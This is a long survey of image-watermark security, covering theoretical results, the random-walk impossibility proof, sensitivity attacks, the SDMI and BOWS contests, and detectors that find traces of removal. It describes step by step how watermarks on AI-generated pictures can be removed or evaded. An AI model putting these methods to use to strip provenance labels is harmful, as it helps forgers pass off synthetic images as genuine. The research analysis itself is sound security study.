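Pierre Moulin (2003), who had studied misalignment with Malvar, replied in *Comments on "Why Watermarking is Nonsense"*. He considered how much computation a detector needs to find a known mark after an unknown distortion. He also stressed the role of the key, which the embedder and detector share and the attacker lacks, and discussed the probability of correct detection under those conditions.

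The point about computation matters because a detector that can search a whole family of distortions may not need a list of individual ones. The reply is indexed under dynamic programming and motion estimation, two techniques that can make such searches much faster. One such family slides each of the example picture's 256 rows sideways by up to three pixels, with neighbouring rows differing by at most one, and contains more than 10<sup>116</sup> distortions. Dynamic programming works down the picture row by row, keeping only the best way of reaching each of the seven possible shifts, and finds the best arrangement in fewer than 5,000 comparisons.

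The search also finds high-scoring arrangements in unmarked pictures by chance. The best of these would score between about 12 and 23 on average, while the correctly aligned mark scores 12.8, so the mark wouldn't stand out. If the detector first filters out enough of the picture to reduce its variation from 40 to 10, the mark scores 51 and is easy to recognise. A fast search can therefore recover a mark from a distortion that nobody tested in advance, provided the distortion belongs to a family the designer can describe and the mark is still there.

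Moulin's emphasis on the key also suggests asking how likely a given no-box attack is to produce a valuable, unprotected version of the image. Researchers can measure this likelihood, and it matters more to an attacker who can't consult the detector than whether such a version exists, which was Herley's question.

Neither point resolves Herley's objection about completeness. A search covers only the family of distortions the designer chose, and regeneration can replace the detail that carried the mark, leaving nothing to realign. Hiding the key doesn't help against a shift either, since a shift misaligns the pattern whatever the key is. Moulin's reply is good reason to reject the claim that there had been no progress, but Herley was still right that success against known distortions couldn't establish security against an attacker who chooses new ones.

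### Why a secret key does not prevent removal

Ingemar Cox, who helped design the NEC mark, later warned against expecting too much of keys. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) compares a cipher's key with the pattern of +1s and −1s in a spread-spectrum watermark. A key for a good cipher is useless if even one bit is wrong, but a guess at a watermark pattern can be wrong in many places and still be accurate enough to remove the mark.

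They treated a correlation of 0.4 with the true pattern as enough to remove a mark while keeping good picture quality. An estimate reaches that correlation when 70% of its signs are right, since 70% − 30% = 40%. In the example picture, the attacker subtracts the estimated pattern at strength 5. On average this cancels 5 × 0.4 = 2 levels, the mark's full strength. Each pixel changes by 5 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 34 decibels. An attacker with the exact pattern would need to change each pixel by only 2 levels.

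For a pattern of n signs, the chance that a random guess is this good is about

P ≈ 2<sup>−0.12n</sup>

compared with 2<sup>−n</sup> for guessing an n-bit cipher key. With 256 signs, the chance is about one in two billion, while the chance of guessing a 256-bit key has 77 zeros after the decimal point. But the pattern in the example picture has 65,536 signs, and a random guess at that would still be hopeless. The comparison is important because it shows that partial information is enough, and marked pictures leak partial information. Averaging many pictures with the same pattern can provide a good estimate. Even guessing each sign from the neighbouring pixels, as the Geneva group did, gives a correlation of about 0.16 if the guesses are right 58% of the time.

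Cox, Doërr and Furon explain that encrypting a message before embedding it can stop outsiders from reading the message or embedding a valid one, but they call encryption "absolutely useless against watermark removal or jamming".

Jamming is a term from military radio, where spread-spectrum methods began. A transmitter that hops unpredictably between many frequencies is hard to jam because the enemy would need enough power to drown out all of them. Similarly, a watermark's attacker can add only so much noise without spoiling the picture. But an image detector, unlike the radio receiver, is not guaranteed to stay synchronised with the signal.

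A public detector would be even harder to defend. Cox, Doërr and Furon describe a mark that anyone can read but nobody can remove as almost the "holy grail" of watermarking. In 2006 they knew of no working method and no proof that one was possible. Some researchers had tried using one key to embed the mark and another to detect it, by analogy with public-key encryption, but anyone with the detection key could still calculate a small change that hid the mark.

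### Defining a secure watermark

To prove that secure watermarking is possible or impossible, researchers first need to define it. *From Weak to Strong Watermarking* (Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, 2007) defines it by comparison with an imaginary perfect system, which keeps a list of every picture it has marked and reports a mark only when a test picture is similar to one on the list. The paper calls a real watermark strong if an attacker has very little chance of finding a picture on which the real detector and the perfect one disagree.

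This covers both evasion and forgery, and it lets the attacker have pictures marked, submit pictures to the detector, and see the answers. An attacker who supplies a picture for marking already has a similar unmarked picture, the original, which would otherwise count as a successful removal. The removal test therefore uses only pictures that the system selects and whose originals the attacker never sees.

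Whether a strong watermark can exist depends on what counts as similar. In one example, the "pictures" are random strings of bits, and two strings are similar if they differ in at most δ places. The detector must find the mark in any string near a marked one, or an attacker can remove the mark, and it must find no mark in any string near an unmarked one, or an attacker can forge it. But a marked string is close to its original, so some strings are near both, and the detector must be wrong about them in one case or the other. Hopper and colleagues prove that some attacker must therefore succeed with probability at least 1/2<sup>δ+1</sup>.

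For δ = 3, that is one attempt in 16. For δ = 100, it is too rare to matter in practice. The result also depends on the strings being completely random, which pictures are not. Hopper and colleagues then construct an artificial world, with its own measure of similarity, in which a strong watermark does exist. Together the two results show that any general proof for or against strong watermarks must depend on the kind of picture and the measure of similarity. Hopper and colleagues left open whether anyone could build a provably strong watermark from standard cryptographic assumptions, even for a contrived measure.

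Their framework also gives a precise meaning to passing StirMark. They define limited attackers who can apply only certain transformations, such as StirMark's resampling, resizing and jitter. A mark could be provably secure against these attackers and still have no protection against anyone who uses a different attack.

Hopper and colleagues also show how to strengthen a weak mark by embedding it many times with independent keys. If the best possible attack removes one mark 90% of the time, it would remove all 20 marks only about 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). The theorem applies only if no feasible attack can exceed that 90%, and measuring the success rate of one known program can't establish this. No designer of an image watermark has established such a limit. A bend that misaligns one of the 20 patterns would also misalign the rest. In the example picture, 20 patterns of strength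 2 would change each pixel by about 9 levels.

### A random walk among equally good pictures

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks on AI-generated content are impossible under two assumptions, even when the attacker doesn't know the key or the type of mark. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality, and weak if it only has to survive a specified set of changes.

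The attack depends on a loose definition of success. The attacker starts with a marked picture that a model made from a prompt, and succeeds by producing an unmarked picture that answers the prompt equally well, even if it looks different. If the prompt asks for a long, winding tropical beach, any equally good unmarked picture of such a beach counts.

The first assumption is that the attacker can test quality. Formally, there is a function Q(x, y) that scores picture y as an answer to prompt x, and the attacker can calculate it. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that often enough preserve quality and eventually lead to every other picture of sufficient quality. The attack then repeats three steps:

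1. It changes the current picture slightly, for instance by redrawing a small square.
2. It scores the result.
3. It keeps the new picture if it scores at least as well as the original marked picture, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

This is a random walk among good pictures. If you shuffle a deck of cards enough times, its order no longer depends on how it started. After enough steps of the walk, the probability of reaching any particular picture likewise depends only on the changes and the quality test. Neither involves the key, so the final picture is effectively chosen without knowledge of the key. The detector should therefore flag it no more often than other unmarked pictures.

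If the false-positive rate is ε and the walk is within a distance d of its final distribution, the attack removes the mark with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)(1 − d)

If both are 1%, that is 98%. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees about half that, because it covers only marked pictures of at least median quality. A longer version raises the guarantee to nearly 1 − ε.

Zhao and colleagues had made the simpler point that no mark with a low false-positive rate can survive a process that ignores its input. The random walk starts from the marked picture, but its result depends less and less on that picture, so it eventually behaves like such a process. The quality test keeps the attacker from ending up with a poor image, such as a grey rectangle.

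### Whether image generators meet the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on two image watermarks, Stable Signature and an older one that came with Stable Diffusion. A second, somewhat weaker diffusion model redrew small random squares of the picture, and a model trained on human preferences rejected changes that made the picture worse. After 100 accepted changes, GPT-4 compared the new picture with the original on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the new picture).

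| | Stable Signature | Older Stable Diffusion mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average p-value before | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |
| Average p-value after | 0.059 | 0.206 |
| GPT-4's comparison | −0.09 | −0.14 |

The p-value is the probability that an unmarked picture would score at least as high. A picture with a p-value of 0.059 would go undetected at a 1% false-positive rate, so the attack worked well on a typical picture, with little loss of quality. But the p-values of unmarked pictures should average about 0.5, so the walk had not yet erased the marks completely.

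That isn't surprising after 100 steps. Each square was 0.02 times the size of the picture. If this refers to area, about 13% of the picture would never have been redrawn (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Even if the picture consisted of 50 independent regions and each step redrew one at random, redrawing them all would take 225 steps on average. The test also used marks that were relatively easy to remove. Ordinary regeneration defeats Stable Signature too, so the walk's success against it is weak evidence that the walk would defeat tougher marks.

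Pleimling and colleagues' success with general image-editing models suggests that image models have since come closer to meeting both assumptions. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues could judge text by prompting a language model, and they expected this to become possible for pictures later. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023), their summary for a wider audience, points out that the attacker could even use the company's own watermarked model as the judge. The judge's answer is only a yes, a no or a number, which leaves almost no room for a watermark.

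Zhang and colleagues expect better models to favour the attacker for this reason. They also suggest a thought experiment in which a prompt has N good answers and the attacker adds an arbitrary condition that only one in N satisfies. On average one good answer remains, so a model that obeyed the prompt exactly would have no choice of output in which to hide a mark. No model in 2023 could follow such a condition, and a company could also break the condition by adding a mark after the image is generated. The thought experiment still shows that a watermark needs some freedom in the output, and the attacker uses the same freedom to remove it.

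An attacker who already has an equally good generator that adds no watermark can make a new picture from the same prompt instead of attacking the marked one. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the attack for someone whose own models are weaker than the one that made the marked picture.

### How long the walk takes

The theorem guarantees success only after enough steps, and the number could be enormous. If g measures how slowly the walk forgets its start (0 for immediately and 1 for never), the number of steps needed is at most proportional to

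1/(1 − g) × log(1/(πd))

where π is the probability of the least likely picture in the final distribution. For real pictures, there are far too many possibilities to calculate g. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack isn't very efficient and regard its generality as its main advantage.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on AI-written text. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the changed text came from. If the walk had removed every trace of the starting answer, the model would have had to guess. Language models identified the right answer in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 single-word changes. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a combined measure of accuracy (the F1 score) against human judgements, and its mistakes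 would add up over a long walk.

The attack removed the marks 26% of the time on average. Human reviewers thought it had worsened 60% of the successful examples they checked, which lowered the success rate to about 10%. Results varied widely. Rewriting one sentence at a time defeated a mark called SIR in 75% of texts, or 49% after human review, while changing single words never defeated a mark called Adaptive. The review used only ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of mark and attack.

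These results show that the guarantee is far from describing a practical attack on text. The walk removed a quarter of the marks even though every text could still be traced to its original, so removing a mark doesn't require erasing all trace of the starting text. A story can keep its characters and plot after losing most of the word choices that carried the mark.

For images, it matters less that a long walk is slow, because regeneration and MarkNull are faster. They lack the theorem's guarantee, but they don't require hundreds of separate quality judgements. The low success rate for text is therefore little reason to rely on an image watermark.

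Small edits may also be unable to turn some good pictures into others without producing a bad one on the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits without ever passing through a bad story. Similarly, redrawing a portrait one small square at a time is unlikely to turn a face from left to right without producing a deformed face on the way, which the quality test would reject. Larger changes can avoid this problem. Mirroring the whole portrait turns the face in a single step, so one of Herley's distant versions could connect good pictures that small edits can't.

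### What counts as the same picture

The random walk can change what the picture shows. In the examples Zhang and colleagues published, the backgrounds and the shapes of objects changed, although the pictures still matched the prompt. This may not matter to someone who wants an attractive beach for a website, but it may matter a great deal to someone who has copied a particular photograph or needs a fake picture of a particular event. The attacker can add requirements to the quality test to preserve particular details, but each one reduces the number of acceptable pictures and makes it harder to move between them.

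If the requirement is to keep the same picture to within a fixed distance, the theorem no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues explicitly allow that a mark might resist an attacker who can make only limited changes. Their proof therefore leaves Hopper and colleagues' question open. The three arguments differ mainly in what they require the attacker to preserve:

| | What the attacker must preserve | Access to the detector | Conclusion |
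|---|---|---|---|
| Herley | The picture's value | Yes | Protecting nearby pictures is not enough |
| Hopper and colleagues | Similarity to the marked picture | Yes | Depends on the kind of picture and the measure of similarity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality as an answer to the prompt | No | A strong mark is impossible if both assumptions hold |

Herley argues that a detector protects too few of the images people would value, as do Zhang and colleagues. Herley relied on examples of valuable images that the detector missed, and on access to the detector to confirm that it missed them. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on the detector's low false-positive rate. A useful detector must leave almost all good images unflagged, so an attacker who moves randomly among them for long enough will probably reach an unflagged one and doesn't need to check. This argument works because they count any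 good answer to the prompt. If the attacker had to preserve a single photograph, a detector could flag every acceptable version of it and still have a low false-positive rate.

StirMark falls between these cases. It kept the content and arrangement of the picture, which Zhang and colleagues don't require of an attack, but it moved the pixels far enough to defeat detectors that relied on exact positions. Its success depended on how the watermarks of 1998 worked, so the theorem doesn't explain it.

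### Limits of the proofs for a particular mark

Shehata, Kolluri and Saxena (2024) reasoned in *CLUE-MARK* that, since a perfect watermark is impossible, they had to choose between secrecy and robustness, and they favored secrecy. They hide a mark in a diffusion model's starting noise, which looks normal in every direction except a secret one, where its values cluster at regular intervals. They prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that nobody without the key can feasibly detect the mark. They designed it to survive only ordinary handling, such as JPEG compression and small changes in brightness, and accept that a skilled user could remove it.

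That choice is reasonable for their purpose, but the impossibility theorem doesn't require every designer to make it. The theorem shows that no watermark can withstand every attacker under its assumptions, though a watermark can still be very hard to remove. Pseudorandom codes combine secrecy with substantial resistance to random errors, up to the limit of half the bits.

The theorem also can't be used to rank marks or predict how long an attack will take. It applies equally to VINE, which a tiny crop defeated, and to RoSteALS, which stayed detectable after both re-watermarking and regeneration. A failed attack doesn't contradict the theorem. StirMark's bend left almost all Tree-Ring marks detectable, but if the theorem's assumptions hold for those pictures, some longer or better-chosen series of changes would remove the marks.

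## Where the two periods differ in access, purpose and use

How well a company's watermark survives in practice depends on whether the people who want to remove it can consult the detector and what they gain by removing it. A company therefore can't predict survival from a theorem about unrestricted attackers. Both attackers' access to the detector and what they gain have changed since Digimarc sold PictureMarc to photographers.

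### What a yes or no gives away

A detector that answers only yes or no can still give away a spread-spectrum pattern. Cox and Linnartz introduced the technique, called the sensitivity attack, and Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, studied it further. Against the simple correlation detector and the 256-by-256 example picture, it works like this:

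1. The attacker damages the marked picture little by little until its score is only just above the threshold, so that changing a single pixel can tip the answer.
2. The attacker brightens one pixel and submits the picture again. If the answer changes to no, brightening the pixel lowered the score, so the pattern has a −1 there. If the answer is still yes, the pattern has a +1.
3. After testing every pixel this way, the attacker goes back to the undamaged picture and subtracts the pattern.

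Testing all the signs takes about 65,536 queries, or 36 hours at two seconds each. The attacker can stop early, because changing 40% of the pixels by 5 levels each in the right direction brings the expected score to zero, with a PSNR of about 38 decibels.

An attacker who can examine how the detector works does not need to query it. The attacker can instead calculate the nearest picture in which the detector finds no mark, a general method that Miller calls a closest-point attack in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* For one scheme, Miller showed that this picture could be closer to the unmarked original than the marked picture was. A public detector would be safe only if this nearest picture were too damaged to use or too hard to find.

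Current detectors are rarely this simple, but attackers can still learn from their outputs. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues that repeatedly queries a detector and needs only a yes-or-no result each time.

### The SDMI challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six anti-piracy technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, SDMI supplied an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a second marked song. Entrants had about three weeks to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They could submit attempts to an online detector, which told them whether they had succeeded, but SDMI gave them no software or description of how the marks worked.

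In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, McGregor and colleagues report that they defeated all four watermarks. They removed one by measuring how it had changed the frequencies of the first song and reversing those changes in the second, which took hardly any understanding of the scheme. When they looked more closely, they found pairs of faint echoes whose delays seemed to repeat every 0.32 seconds. They then found a patent that described much the same method.

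Comparing marked and unmarked songs also exposed two of the other marks. One added short bursts of sound near 1,350 hertz. Two separate attacks defeated it: the researchers shifted the song's pitch by about a quarter-tone in one and filtered out those frequencies in the other. The second mark cut narrow notches in the song's spectrum, and the researchers filled them in.

Their attack on the remaining mark was much closer to StirMark. They delayed the song by up to 0.6 milliseconds, or 27 samples, with the delay rising and falling every 3.3 seconds, and the detector could no longer find the mark. They had worked out this distortion while studying one of the other marks, and applying it didn't require an unmarked copy. This attack is therefore better evidence than the other three of how easily misalignment defeats a detector.

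The researchers gave up their share of a small cash prize because accepting it required signing a confidentiality agreement. In April 2001 SDMI's lawyer warned them that disclosing what they had learned could expose them to legal action under US copyright law, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported. IT World Canada reported that they had planned to present the paper in Pittsburgh that month but first presented it later that year, at the USENIX Security Symposium.

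SDMI is a weaker precedent for no-box attacks than StirMark because entrants had a marked and an unmarked copy of the same song, and a detector to confirm their guesses. Craver and colleagues point out that real pirates would have had even more information than the entrants did. That was true of copy control, since SDMI planned to put a detector in every music player, but it is less true when a company keeps its detector on its own servers.

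### The BOWS contest

The first BOWS contest (Break Our Watermarking System) tested an image watermark the same way. From December 2005 to March 2006, entrants tried to make the mark unreadable in three greyscale pictures while keeping the PSNR above 30 decibels. They could use an online detector to check whether the mark was gone and what PSNR they had achieved. The organisers revealed the marking method only after this first phase, then kept the contest open for three more months.

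Westfeld (2006), in *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, measured how much of each simple change it took to hide the mark:

| Change | Strawberry | Woodland path | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of added noise | 27–32 | 29–37 | 27–30 |
| Brightness reduced to | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Rotation | 0.53° | 0.22° | 0.26° |

The mark was readable in pictures so dark that they had only four shades of grey, but rotating a picture by about half a degree or less made it unreadable. EIKONAmark had shown the same strength and weakness in 1998. None of the rotated pictures qualified for the contest, because moving a picture's contents lowers its PSNR so much. One picture shifted by a single pixel scored just 19.8 decibels, while a version with obvious flaws in the sky scored 30.8.

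Westfeld's best results came from a sensitivity attack that used about 100,000 detector queries per picture. It hid the mark in all three pictures with a PSNR between 57 and 61 decibels. About 95% of the pixels were unchanged, and no pixel changed by more than 4 levels. No attack made without access to a detector preserves image quality nearly as well.

Limiting the number of queries can make such an attack very slow. The contest at first allowed 40 queries a day from each internet address, so 100,000 queries from one address would have taken nearly seven years. In January the organisers raised the limit to 5,000, which cut the time to 20 days. Someone with many addresses could have gone faster under either limit.

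Inconsistent detector results also slowed Westfeld down. In an early attempt, 308 of the 4,096 values tested seemed to remove the mark both when increased and when decreased, which should not happen with a simple correlation detector. Westfeld suspected that the detector's decoding method blurred the threshold, which other researchers had proposed doing deliberately as a defence. The inconsistency ruined that attempt but not a later one, which started with a few large changes and spread them over more and more values.

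The near-perfect pictures show what an attacker can do with a detector that accepts a great many queries, so we can learn little from them about no-box attacks. The rotation result is more relevant. Westfeld used the detector to find the smallest angle that worked, but an attacker without one could rotate the picture by a full degree.

### Who can consult a detector now

Access varies widely among current marks. For many research marks, anyone can download the program that reads them. Google keeps SynthID's networks private, but the public can get at least some detection results by asking its chatbot Gemini, as Cao and colleagues did.

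They used Gemini only to check finished pictures, so their success against SynthID still counts as a no-box result. Someone who used its answers to guide repeated edits would have oracle access. Such an attack would probably take far fewer queries than a sensitivity attack, because the attacker only wants one picture to pass and doesn't need to learn the pattern.

People attacking photographers' watermarks in the 1990s had similar access to a detector, since anyone with Photoshop could check whether an attack on PictureMarc had worked. StirMark was notable because attackers who used it usually didn't need to check.

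The digital-rights group EFF argues that neither a public nor a secret detector works well. People can keep editing a picture until it passes a public detector, while a secret one requires everyone to send their pictures, including private ones, to the company that added the mark. A social media site would have to do this for every post. A company can compromise by answering a limited number of queries, as the BOWS organisers did, but a site that labels millions of posts needs far more answers than an attacker does.

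### From copy control to labels

Edward Felten, who helped break the SDMI marks, ranked ways of using watermarks in *How Watermarks Fail*, a 2006 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker. He argued that watermarks work best when the owner publishes only one version of each file, keeps the mark's location secret, and doesn't put a detector in any device the public can buy. The owner could then search broadcasts or the internet for marked files. Putting detectors in consumer devices makes a mark weaker, because people can take the devices apart or use them to test attacks. Giving each customer a differently marked copy is weaker still, because customers can compare their copies and see where the marks differ. Marks are weakest when the owner gives out different copies and also tells everyone how to read the marks.

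Felten thought watermarks suited copy protection poorly because it requires either detectors in devices or a separate mark for each customer. An AI company with a private detector is much closer to the best case in his ranking, since its users normally receive only the marked picture and have no unmarked copy to compare it with. But they can generate thousands of other pictures with the same mark, which helps them remove a fixed pattern by averaging. The ranking also leaves out StirMark's approach, which needs neither a second copy nor a detector.

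Copy protection is also fragile because once one person removes the mark, everyone else can copy that person's file. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of removing the mark from a song, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. If the same people each try to remove the label from a different AI-generated picture, with the same chance of success, about 9,990 of the pictures keep their labels.

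Copyright evidence falls between these two. Removing the mark from one photograph doesn't affect the owner's claim to any other. The owner can also rely on the original photograph and perhaps other proof of ownership, which a website checking AI-generated pictures doesn't have.

Most people have no reason to remove labels, which is a large advantage. *Digital Watermarking Security* points out that some uses of watermarks need no security because nobody gains by disrupting the mark. Keeping AI-generated pictures out of future models' training data may be one such use. In that case, a label only has to survive what ordinary users and websites do to pictures.

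*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that ordinary editing with a diffusion model breaks the assumptions behind many robust watermarks, even when the person editing isn't trying to remove a watermark. It also describes people who fall between innocent users and determined attackers. They suspect that editing might weaken a watermark and choose a popular editor partly for that reason. They don't need a special program or any knowledge of the watermark.

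The main danger is that people will take a missing label as proof that a picture is genuine. Suppose half the pictures on a website are AI-generated and the site finds marks in 90% of those. A picture in which it finds no mark still has about a 9% chance of being AI-generated. If only half of the AI-generated pictures came from companies that add marks, and the site finds 90% of those marks, the chance rises to about 35%. The chance could be much higher for a picture that someone has a strong reason to fake, since a forger is more likely than an ordinary user to remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one.

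Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, explains that each developer can build a detector only for its own mark, so a website checking for many companies' marks would need to run all of their detectors. If 20 independent detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate, about 18% of unmarked pictures will set off at least one. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% rate would be low enough for many uses.

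### Whether removal leaves a trace

Removing a watermark may leave other evidence in the image. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), Goonatilake and Ateniese trained classifiers to recognise pictures altered by removal attacks. A single classifier covering six attacks was about 98% accurate and, at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, detected 97.6% of attacked pictures. Separate classifiers for each attack detected at least 99%.

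The classifier was trained and tested on pictures from a pool of about 158,000, including photographs, artworks and AI-generated images, all 512 by 512 pixels. For the three attacks that could process any picture quickly, half the pool stayed clean and the other half went through the attack. Some pictures in both groups also received light edits, such as cropping and JPEG compression, so that the classifier couldn't treat these edits as signs of watermark removal. Each picture was kept in the same set, training or test, as all its altered copies.

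They then used each of five methods to attack 150 pictures that had a pseudorandom-code mark, and counted how many results met each of three conditions.

| Attack | Mark undetected | Change within the quality limit | Attack undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| Redrawing as the next video frame | 150 | 6 | 0 |
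| Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 |

Only one of the 750 pictures met all three conditions. That total depends on where the researchers set the quality limit, but the values in the last column don't. Even regeneration left a clear trace, although it almost never hid this watermark.

These classifiers had been trained on examples of the attacks they had to recognise. *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal* (Evennou and Kijak, 2026) tested unfamiliar attacks by training a classifier on three of four attacks and testing it on the fourth. The average AUC fell from 0.998 for familiar attacks to 0.902 for unfamiliar ones. Two of the attacks were still easy to recognise, with AUCs of about 0.98, but the AUC for a diffusion regeneration attack was only 0.77, and the classifier caught just 13% of its images. A new attack that does little visible damage could therefore escape notice for a while.

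Ordinary compression and resizing can also make attacks harder to detect. After JPEG compression at quality 75, an earlier version of Goonatilake and Ateniese's classifier for UnMarker detected 75% of attacked pictures at a 1% false-positive rate and 28% at 0.1%. When they imitated a social media site's processing by resizing and compressing the pictures twice, the AUC fell to 0.77 for UnMarker but stayed at 0.995 or higher for the other five attacks.

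At a more practical false-positive rate of 0.1%, Evennou and Kijak's classifier caught about 80% of pictures altered by the easiest attack to recognise but only 25% of those altered by diffusion regeneration, even though it had trained on both. They note that a site handling a million pictures a day would still flag about 1,000 clean ones. If another 1,000 pictures had been attacked and the classifier caught 40% of them, only 400 of the 1,400 flagged pictures would have been attacked. They therefore suggest that a site screening every picture use the classifier to choose which ones to review more closely.

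A trace also doesn't reveal why someone changed a picture, as *RemTraceNet* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. The paper trained separate classifiers for 23 operations, with 100 examples of each, and their average detection rate was 83% to 88% at a 1% false-positive rate. The comparison pictures didn't systematically include ones that websites had recompressed. Twelve of the operations were conventional changes to a picture's signal or geometry, which people often make for innocent reasons.

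AI editing raises the same difficulty. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested their classifiers on pictures that had received a gentler version of each generative attack, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.4% to 4% of them. An ordinary AI edit can change a picture far more than these gentler versions do, so it might cause more false alarms. Flagging everyone who uses an AI editor would do very little to identify who was trying to remove a mark.

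Traces are least useful against simple attacks, such as the crop that hides a pseudorandom-code mark. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that such an attack can blend in if people often crop pictures anyway. A classifier might detect the crop but fail to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user. Regeneration is easier to treat as suspicious, at least until AI editing becomes as common as cropping.

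A trace classifier also needs the same protection as a watermark detector. When Goonatilake and Ateniese gave an attacker full access to one of their classifiers, 99.97% of the pictures got past it after small changes. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures separated them perfectly from clean ones, so defenders can respond, but only once they have examples. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, in an idealised model, an attacker can remove a watermark without any trace by replacing the marked detail with exactly the kind of detail a clean picture would have. They don't know how to do this for real image generators.

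### What the law asks of a mark

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite two laws that set standards for marks on AI-generated content. The EU AI Act calls for marks that are sufficiently reliable and robust. California's SB 942 requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Both laws limit these requirements to what is technically feasible. This limit is important because no known mark would meet California's standard against every attack.

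California's wording resembles the record industry's 1997 request for an unremovable mark. The EU's wording is easier to satisfy, but "robust" means little until someone specifies the attacks, the acceptable damage and the false-positive rate. Regulators could also repeat the StirMark benchmark's mistake by averaging results across many everyday edits.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

EFF thinks watermarks are unlikely to work because they must survive removal attempts by people who know about them and can alter the picture however they like. It prefers having cameras attach signed records to genuine photographs, since publishers want to keep that proof. But it concedes that most cameras will never do this, so a missing record wouldn't prove that a picture was fake. EFF also expects governments that run disinformation campaigns to use their own generators without adding watermarks.

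Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, compare watermarking with other kinds of computer security. They want lawmakers to decide which threats matter before requiring marks, and they warn that breaking a defence often takes fewer resources than building it. They also cite the rule that a defence should never fail silently. Watermarking breaks this rule when a mark is removed, because the picture then looks just like one that never had a mark. Their article is mainly about text. Text has much less room for a hidden signal than a picture does, so some of their objections are weaker for images, but the objection about silent failure applies fully to both.

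Srinivasan accepts that a motivated person can remove a mark, but argues that labelling most AI-generated content would still be worthwhile and that a mark should make evasion hard enough that few people bother. Srinivasan expects such marks to be useful mainly for popular generators and of limited use when the stakes are high. EFF also accepts that marks may help when people share pictures without meaning to deceive, so the two disagree less about determined forgers than about how many other people will evade the marks.

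How widespread evasion becomes depends on how much skill it takes. In early 2024 Srinivasan thought that fooling trained detectors required enough skill to prevent mass evasion, and wrote that cropping and rotation do not easily degrade Tree-Ring marks. Yeh and colleagues' tests contradict the point about cropping, so anyone with a phone can already evade Tree-Ring detection by cropping an image, perhaps by accident. Removing other marks requires a regeneration program, but only one person has to write it. Others can then use it without understanding watermarks, as most StirMark users could in 1997.
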